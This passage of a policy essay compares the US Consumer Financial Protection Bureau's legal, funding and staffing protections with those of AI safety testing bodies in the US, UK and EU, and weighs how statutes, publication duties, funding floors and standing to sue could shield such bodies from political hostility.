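| Appointment of the head | President and Senate; the president can dismiss at will | Executive branch, without a Senate vote | Civil service | The Commission |
| Staff protection | Civil service rules and, for now, an injunction against layoffs | Civil service rules | Civil service rules and employment law | EU staff rules; many specialists have temporary contracts |
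| Outsiders able to sue | Some have won, but the main appeal is undecided | Hard, with no statutory duties to enforce | Hard, for the same reason | Companies can contest fines; other outsiders have narrow routes |
| Organized allies | Consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, some firms | AI developers, advocacy groups, members of both parties | Ministers of both main parties, security agencies | Consumer and digital rights groups, members of the European Parliament |

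### What a statute would add

The Bureau's record and Lewis's study of agency closures both suggest that a law protects an agency well against closure. The AI bodies have done reasonably well without one so far. The British institute passed from a Conservative government to a Labour one in 2024, and the American center from Biden to Trump. Both were renamed but kept testing models. But neither has yet faced a leader who wanted to close it, as the Bureau did in 2025. Because no statute establishes the American center, a commerce secretary could close it by memo, and opponents would have no law to cite against the decision.

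Getting a statute can also require concessions. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have drafted a broader framework that would write the center into law but also override many state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

The Bureau's experience makes that a worrying trade. After the Bureau gave up on Capital One, New York could pursue the company only because Congress had left room for the states in 2010. If Congress both wrote the center into law and suspended state AI laws, a hostile administration could let the center go idle, and for three years many states could do little about it. The trade would look better if the same law gave developers firm duties that somebody other than the administration could enforce.

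### Duties that outsiders can check

Specific statutory duties kept the Bureau's complaint line running in 2025, but vaguer duties did little to protect its examinations. A law requiring the center to "evaluate advanced AI systems" would therefore protect very little, because the center could comply by doing one evaluation a year.

Suppose the law instead required the center to publish a report within 60 days of each major release by a large American developer, listing the tests the center ran for cyber and biological risks, the results, and any tests it wanted to run but couldn't. A director who disliked this work could still do it badly, as Mulvaney did with his thin reports to Congress. But readers could see that Mulvaney's reports had shrunk, and they could also see if the center missed a deadline.

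The EU's AI Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for a code of practice for general-purpose models. The Commission published the code on July 10, over two months late. The deadline let everyone see that the code was late and probably made it harder to drop.

A public record may matter more for an AI body than it did for the Bureau, because the center mainly produces information, while the Bureau mainly produced refunds and court orders. The ABC News story compares the center with the federal agency that crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency can buy its cars from a dealer. The center can test a model that is already on sale, but it needs the developer's help to see one before release, so requiring the center to publish would work poorly without also requiring developers to give access. If access were voluntary, a duty to publish might even make companies less willing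 to cooperate.

The law would also need an exception for results that would help an attacker, such as a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, and an administration could stretch that exception to cover embarrassing findings. A list of required tests would become outdated quickly. The Bureau's 2010 duties still made sense in 2025 because people still had mortgages and complaints, but an evaluator may learn almost nothing now from a test that was hard for AI in 2024. It would be safer for Congress to set the date and headings of each report and let the center choose the tests.

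In September 2026, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* called on the White House to publish its framework for reviewing advanced models, something no law required it to do. The signatories argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes AI laws.

### Money with a floor

Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026, which, like the Bureau's transfer cap, sets a maximum but no minimum. A hostile commerce secretary could try to spend less, although the 1974 law on withheld funds might limit this.

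Separate funding protected the Bureau mainly from Congress, which is probably not the protection the center needs most. The House committee approved the center's bill unanimously, and several members thought the funding was too low. The center's more likely opponent is someone in the executive branch, so requiring officials to spend a minimum sum on testing would help more. Congress would then lose the freedom to cut the center's budget in a tight year, and the center might waste money if it couldn't hire enough good people.

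Fees from AI companies could also fund the center, as fees from banks fund several bank regulators. But there are thousands of banks and only a handful of leading AI companies. If one of those companies provided a quarter of the center's income and could withdraw from testing at will, the center would find it hard to publish a damaging report about it. Fees make more sense once companies are required to participate.

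A funding cut can also do more damage to a smaller body. After its funding cap was cut by nearly half, the Bureau could still fund more than a thousand employees. Halving the center's funding would leave $5 million, which might not cover a small team of specialists and the computing power they need.

### A protected head

Restrictions on who may lead the Bureau delayed its redirection somewhat in 2017. Since *Slaughter*, Congress can't give even that much protection to the head of an agency that makes rules and sues companies.

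Congress might still be able to limit a president's power to fire the center's director if the center only tests and reports, because in *Slaughter* the Court distinguished investigating and informing from the power to sue. The Court did not say where it would draw the line, so such a limit could be struck down. Congress probably could not protect the director this way if it also let the director block a dangerous release.

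Firing an agency's head does not always give political leaders control of its work. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official jobs figures, on the day it released a weak jobs report, despite her four-year term. But the agency kept publishing its figures, on a schedule that markets and journalists watched closely. An AI safety body that publishes on a regular schedule and has many readers might gain some of the same protection.

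Warren returned to the idea of a commission in July 2023, when she and Republican senator Lindsey Graham proposed one for the largest technology platforms. It would have had five members, no more than three from one party. This design was a reasonable response in 2023 to what Mulvaney had done, but it would achieve much less now that a president can fire the members from the other party.

Requiring Senate confirmation for the center's director would make it harder to install someone for a few days, as officials did in April. But senators could use confirmation to keep the post empty, as they did at the Bureau. The center needs a director who understands AI testing, and few such people will wait a year for a vote on a job that pays a government salary.

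### Scientists can leave

Jackson's injunction stopped mass layoffs at the Bureau but not resignations, which could do much more harm at an AI body. A team of 40 might have only five people who know how to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. If those five left, the team would still have 88 percent of its staff but could no longer do one of its main jobs. An AI company could hire all five in a week, probably at several times their pay.

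Protection against dismissal does little to stop scientists from leaving. They stay if they have interesting models to test, enough computing power and permission to publish, and if they believe that somebody acts on their results. A leader could take those things away without firing anyone. Mulvaney redirected the Bureau with nearly all of its staff in place because its lawyers and examiners could do other useful work there. A specialist in biological risks is less likely to stay if reassigned to writing procurement guidance.

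Congress could let the center pay more and hire faster, and remove the cap on technical experts. It could also fund university groups and independent testers that keep copies of the center's methods. This would cost little and give departing scientists somewhere to work other than the companies they had been testing. It wouldn't give those groups access to unreleased models or classified information, so they would be better able to preserve the center's knowledge than to continue its work.

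### Letting outsiders sue

The nonprofit groups that won an order on the Bureau's funding could show a judge exactly what they would lose, because they used data that the Bureau must publish.

Nobody has a similar claim on the American center or the British institute. If the center stopped testing for biological risks, everyone would be slightly less safe, but American courts require plaintiffs to show an injury particular to them. A duty to publish would also help here, because a hospital network that relied on the center's reports to choose its software, or a researcher who used the data, could sue if the center failed to publish a report.

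Such suits can force an official to take a specific action, but they are a poor way to make the official do it well. They are also slow. If a suit over the release of a safety report took as long as the union's case already has, the model the report covered would be long out of date by the time a court ordered its release. Companies could use the same courts to block unfavorable reports, and an agency that expects lawsuits may publish only what its lawyers can defend.

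### Friends with their own reasons

The Bureau's opponents were mostly the firms it regulated, whereas AI developers have so far supported the American center. In October 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic were among more than 60 companies and organizations that urged Congress to make the center's predecessor permanent, and by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to increase the center's funding. In this respect the center looks more like the Development Finance Corporation, which Congress enlarged in 2025, than like the Bureau.

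The companies have good reasons for this. The center can tell them about threats that only the government knows of, and a federal tester may help them argue against fifty sets of state rules. Its approval could also reassure customers. They give up little in return, because the center can't stop a release. AI companies might defend testing but oppose any power to act on the results, much as the financial technology firms defended only the Bureau's rule on customer data.

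The limited powers of these bodies make them politically safer but less able to restrain AI companies. If the Commission fines a large American company under the AI Act, the EU AI Office will probably make the kind of enemies the Bureau had, including some in Washington. The Bureau's history is therefore a better guide to the EU AI Office, and to what the American center might become, than to the American center as it is now.

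Security agencies are another source of support that the Bureau never had. Officials willing to cut a consumer regulator may hesitate to stop tests of whether AI models could help someone build bioweapons, or assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's. Both the American and British bodies shifted their focus toward security in 2025, which probably made them easier for new political leaders to keep.

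The drawback is a narrower mission and more secrecy. The British institute gave up work on bias. If the intelligence agencies took over the American center's testing, it could become very secure and well funded while the public learned almost nothing from it. Members of Congress might get a classified briefing, but independent researchers could not check the method. That may be acceptable to people who want AI tests mainly to protect the country from attack, but it would be a serious loss for anyone who wants them to inform the public about the companies.

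### Should an untested mission have protection?

Congress created the Bureau after a financial crisis that had hurt millions of people. AI safety bodies exist mostly to prevent disasters that haven't happened, using tests whose value is still uncertain. An opponent of shielding these bodies from political change could reasonably ask why today's officials should bind future voters to their guesses. Bias and misinformation were prominent worries in 2023, but by 2025 two elected governments preferred to focus on security. If the founders had made their original priorities permanent, those governments could not have changed them.

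Insulation might also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Republican senators focused their campaign against the Bureau on its insulation. The center currently has supporters in both parties. A bill that gave it a protected director and its own funding could turn a small technical office into a partisan issue, and the center might lose the unanimous support it had in June.

The second argument is weaker than it looks. The financial industry fought the Bureau before anyone called its structure unconstitutional, and an ordinary yearly budget did not save USAID, so having only modest protections doesn't guarantee that a body will be left alone. But the warning about timing is sound, because a body that asks for strong protection before it has shown its worth gives opponents an easy argument.

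The first argument is a good reason not to protect a list of priorities, or a director's freedom to pursue them for years after an election. But it does little to justify letting a government hide test results, since voters need those results to judge whether the mission is worthwhile. A president could tell the center to drop a whole line of research and still be required to report the change, so elected officials would make the decision and answer for it.

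Congress could also protect the center for a limited time. The House bill authorizes money only through 2032, and the AI Act orders a review of the EU office by August 2028. An end date lets a later majority reconsider after seeing how the tests have worked, but it also lets opponents end the protection by doing nothing when the date arrives. The Development Finance Corporation got through such a deadline in 2025 because it had the right political supporters. The center would probably do well today too, but its prospects in 2032 may depend on whether it has by then published a report that cost one of its supporters money.
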